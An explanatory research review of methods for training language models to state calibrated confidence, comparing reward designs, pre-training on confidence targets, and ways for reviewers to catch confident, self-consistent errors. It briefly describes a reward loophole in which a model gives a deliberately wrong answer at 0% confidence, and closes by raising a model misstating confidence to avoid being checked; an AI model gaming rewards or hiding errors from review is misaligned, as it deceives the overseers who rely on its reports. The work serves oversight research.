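Readers respond to misplaced and well-placed hedges in much the same way, so their decisions depend on how reliably a model expresses more confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones. Developers can try to improve this ordering by training models to state their confidence more accurately. In recent experiments, this training made the overall level of confidence much more accurate but improved the ordering less reliably, and the gains often shrank on unfamiliar subjects. The training also does little about false answers that a model gives every time, which tend to rank among its most confident answers.

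### What three rewards pay for

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Let *y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *c* be the confidence the model states. The usual reward is

reward = *y*

A training reward based only on correctness ignores confidence. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and an error receives the same penalty at 99% confidence as at 10%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about benchmarks in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, arguing that scoring by accuracy alone rewards unwarranted guessing.

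Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty, in a method they call RLCR:

reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, this reward averages

*p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. The *y* term is essential because, with the penalty alone, a model could give an answer it was sure was wrong, state 0% and receive no penalty. A logarithmic penalty has the same flaw even with the *y* term, because the penalty has no upper limit. A model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would get a higher reward on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0%.

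Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, reward the ordering instead. Their method, RLSR, pools *n* answers to many questions and sorts them by confidence. The answer in position *r*, counting up from the least confident, gets the weight

*w* = 1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *r* + 1)

A correct answer adds its weight *w* to the score, and a wrong one subtracts it. In a pool of ten, the weights run from 0.10 to 2.93, so the penalty for an error is 29 times as large at the highest weight as at the lowest.

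The ten claims used earlier show what each reward reinforces. Models A and B rank the claims identically, but A is far too confident and B is too doubtful. Model C gives every claim a confidence of 0.6, which matches the model's overall accuracy.

| Average reward per claim | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correct answers with Brier penalty | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
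| Ranking | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

The first reward depends on neither the level of confidence nor its ordering across claims. The ranking reward does not depend on level, so models A and B receive the same reward. The Brier-type reward depends on both, but model C receives nearly as much as B and much more than A. An overconfident model can therefore raise this reward considerably by giving every claim the same well-chosen confidence score, which removes the ordering.

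### Results with the Brier-type reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

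| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Training for correct answers alone raised accuracy, but the model's stated confidence did not usefully rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct. RLCR improved both the level and the ordering of confidence, but accuracy was about one point lower. On the other question sets, the ordering was still better, but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 means the percentages are too inaccurate to be taken literally. The reward mattered more than the instructions, since prompting the model trained only for correct answers to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

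Some of the ordering was already available in the token probabilities of that same model's answers, which had an AUROC of 0.72 on the first set of questions, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. For questions like these, RLCR mostly added to the stated confidence a signal that developers could already get from token probabilities. This still helps chat users, who can't see those probabilities. On the other sets, token probabilities reached only 0.60, so RLCR added more there. The missing paragraphs may also have made the ordering easier to learn, since a model can lower its confidence whenever a paragraph is missing, without judging what it knows.

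In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.67. A second model, trained only to predict whether the answers were right, reached 0.78. RLCR also reached 0.78 after a warm-up on 500 worked examples with written analyses of uncertainty, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up.

### Confidence values the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, and many models almost never state low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three open-weight models before training, and fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 0.5 (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*).

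They show that the training pressure on a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. If the model states value *i* with probability *π*ᵢ, the pressure is

*π*ᵢ × (average reward for value *i* − average reward overall).

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and gives its confidence as 0.95 in 99% of attempts and 0.5 in the other 1%. A confidence of 0.5 earns more reward on average, but the training pressure towards it is only 0.002. If the model gave the two values equally often, the pressure would be 0.051, about 25 times as strong.

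Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 60% of the answers to a question are right, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They balance the examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the correct ones.

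The results for Qwen3-8B are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones. All the training questions were mathematical.

| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Correct answers only | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
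| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Wang, Luo and colleagues report that ECE fell during RLCR training but AUROC did not rise. That fits poorly with the benchmark results, where AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.824 in mathematics. The crowding of scores seems to limit how much the ranking of answers can improve, without preventing improvement. On the general benchmarks, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but lowered AUROC, so the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely overall while its ranking of answers got worse.

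Training also worked less well when the model expressed confidence in words rather than numbers. When the model had to choose among "low", "medium" and "high", RLCR gave an AUROC of 0.736 in mathematics, compared with 0.818 for probabilities with two decimal places. Three labels produce many ties. CalibSFT raised both figures, but the one for words remained lower.

### Training on the ordering itself

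Luo and colleagues compared their ranking reward with RLCR, using the same Qwen2.5-7B model and a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs. The ranking reward gave a better area under the risk-coverage curve (0.44 against 0.51, where lower is better) but a worse ECE (0.24 against 0.05). In the highest-confidence tenth of answers, 66.0% were correct with the ranking reward and 53.5% with RLCR.

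On questions that the trained models all got right or all got wrong, RLCR's average confidence was 0.45 for right answers and 0.39 for wrong ones. With the ranking reward, the averages were 0.89 and 0.52. The wider gap therefore wasn't simply because one model answered better. A developer who plans to recalibrate anyway might reasonably prefer the model trained with the ranking reward.

The ranking reward also did better than RLCR on six other question sets, with an area of 0.41 compared with 0.46 (lower is better). The untrained model scored 0.44, so by this measure RLCR had made the ordering on those sets slightly less useful. Damani and colleagues, however, found that RLCR clearly improved AUROC with the same model and the same six sets. The area also depends on accuracy, but that probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

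Better ordering also did not make many answers safe to accept. Luo and colleagues chose confidence cutoffs on 1,272 medical exam questions to reach 75% accuracy, then applied them to 1,273 new ones. For the model trained with the ranking reward, 3.0% of the new answers were accepted and 78.9% of those were correct (about 30 of 38). For RLCR, 1.4% were accepted and 72.2% of those were correct (about 13 of 18). These samples are too small to show that either method reaches the 75% target more reliably.

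A ranking loss can also act on token probabilities. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem. If *t* is the average log probability per token of the right solution minus that of the wrong one, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−*t*/*τ*))

where *τ* sets how sharply the loss changes. The loss is large when the wrong solution has the higher probability and close to zero when the right one is well ahead, so training concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. They prove that ordinary training for correct answers is equivalent to using −*t* as the loss, which pushes equally hard on every pair, including those already in the right order. In their experiments, such training raised accuracy while the AUROC within each problem fell. Their own loss improved that AUROC by up to 15% in a small mathematics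 model, with accuracy about as high or higher.

### Whether ratings and comparisons improve together

A model can rank its answers by rating its confidence in each one or by comparing them in pairs. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested whether training GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B in one of these skills would improve the other.

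The researchers sampled ten answers to each training question and counted how many matched the most common one. For ratings, the model learned to state how often answers with that much agreement were right. If answers with eight matches out of ten were right 35% of the time, the target was about 0.35. For comparisons, the model saw two questions and learned to pick the one whose sampled answers agreed more. The training questions covered academic subjects, school arithmetic and trivia.

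Confidence ratings improved greatly on new questions from the three sets used in training. GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC rose by 0.17 on average and its ECE fell by 0.57. On common misconceptions, medicine and law, which were not in the training data, AUROC rose by only 0.05 and ECE fell by 0.03. For misconceptions, ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18 even though AUROC improved from 0.67 to 0.73.

The next table averages GPT-4.1 mini's results on those three new subjects. The last two columns show how often the model picked the question with more agreement and, when it answered only one of the two correctly, how often it picked that one.

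| Trained on | Ratings: AUROC | Ratings: ECE | Picks more agreement | Picks correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Ratings | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Comparisons | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Training on comparisons didn't improve ratings, and training on ratings didn't reliably improve comparisons. Training on both gave the best results for GPT-4.1 mini. For Llama, training on both improved ratings but gave worse comparisons than training on comparisons alone (0.66 versus 0.69 for picking the question with more agreement).

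Steyvers, Belem and Smyth conclude that models learn rating and comparing as separate routines. Some of the failure to transfer between the two tasks may instead come from timing, since the model rated an answer after writing it but compared two questions before answering either.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth also trained GPT-4.1 mini to state the raw share of matching answers, without converting it to accuracy. AUROC was essentially the same, but ECE was 0.27 higher. The marked answers had therefore corrected only the level of confidence, not its ordering. The model had learned the ordering from how often its own answers agreed, so a mistake it makes every time would not lower its confidence.

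### What trained confidence tracks

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered medicine, arithmetic and a range of academic subjects. On topics held out of the training data, the correlation between confidence and that probability rose from 0.04 to 0.73. The first figure is for numbers the models stated and the second is for a trained readout of their internal activations, so part of the rise may come from the change of format.

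Yax and colleagues then asked whether the confidence followed accuracy or merely how concentrated the model's answers were:

concentration = 1 − *H* / log *M*, with *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i* and *M* is the number of options. Concentration is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The concentration is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but the probability of the correct option is 0.97 if the model favours it and 0.01 if it doesn't.

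For Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. On medical questions, confidence correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was much too high on many medical questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option.

The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test topics were quite different from those in training. But whether confidence tracks accuracy or concentration seems to depend more on distance from the training data than on subject, because the confidence of models trained on arithmetic switched to tracking concentration when they were tested on medicine or academic subjects. Across 38,581 individual test questions, confidence was also closer to accuracy near the training data and closer to concentration further away.

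A model may learn how accurate it is on familiar kinds of question and rely elsewhere on how settled its answer is. Settledness is often a useful signal, since its correlation with accuracy is high (0.81), but it can't distinguish a settled false answer from a settled true one. The models tested were small and answered without reasoning, so larger reasoning models could behave differently.

### Errors at the top of the list

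Suppose a model has learned the wrong opening date for a bridge from a widely copied web page and gives that date every time. In a list of 100 claims ranked by confidence, ten are false. Seven of the false claims change from sample to sample and rank lowest. The other three, including the opening date, never change and rank highest. A reviewer working up from the bottom finds errors in the first seven claims, then reads 90 true ones in a row. Long before reaching the top, the reviewer would reasonably conclude that the rest of the list was sound.

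The AUROC of this list is 0.70, which is typical of recent models. A list with errors scattered throughout could have the same AUROC, and continued checking of that list would keep finding some. AUROC therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer could find a model's remaining errors by checking more answers.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common self-consistent errors are, counting an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models of this kind improve.

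Every confidence signal Tan and colleagues tried was worse at detecting these errors. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| p(true) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The first row is less informative than the others because it follows largely from the definition: Tan and colleagues selected the second group for complete agreement. A probe with an AUROC of 0.79 detects many of the errors made with high consistency, which Yax and colleagues suggest may be undetectable from inside the model. The probe may partly have learned which questions are hard. Its performance can't come only from recognising familiar questions, because it still reached 0.73 when trained on trivia and tested on science.

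Reasoning can reduce a model's errors while making those that remain harder to catch by sampling again. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions. With reasoning on, the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. But in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, typically by about 13 percentage points.

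### Finding confident errors

A reviewer can find confident errors by checking some high-confidence claims at random. If 3% of those claims are false, 23 random checks have an even chance of finding at least one error, and 99 have a 95% chance. An overseer who handles many answers could use four fifths of each week's checks on the lowest-confidence claims and the rest on a random sample of the others, and the random checks would soon accumulate. The reviewer can use them to estimate how many confident errors there are, but not to locate the errors outside the sample. When a check finds an error, the reviewer can look for other claims on the same subject or from the same source.

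A second model can help check every claim. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B repeatedly gave that same answer on only 9.6%. Adding a probe of a second model's activations raised the score in the table from 0.79 to 0.87. The method in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* takes little enough compute to run on every answer, because the second model only has to read the finished answer once.

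The 9.6% probably understates how often models share mistakes, since it counts only errors that both models repeated in every sample. On the graduate science questions where GPT-4.1 and Claude models chose the same wrong option, Ding found that about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of Claude's gave that option. On one of the questions, every model chose the same option but the answer key listed another, so the key could be wrong instead.

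*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests pairs of models on a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, the contradiction reveals an error without labeled answers. But when both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their agreement looks the same as agreement on the truth. Combining both models' activations detected these shared errors no better than using one model's, and an ordinary truth probe did better. A document or database, when available, is a stronger check than another model, provided that it and the model didn't both get the error from the same false page.

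All these tests concern honest mistakes, so they don't show what happens to the ordering when a model has an incentive to misstate its confidence, for example to keep a claim from being checked.
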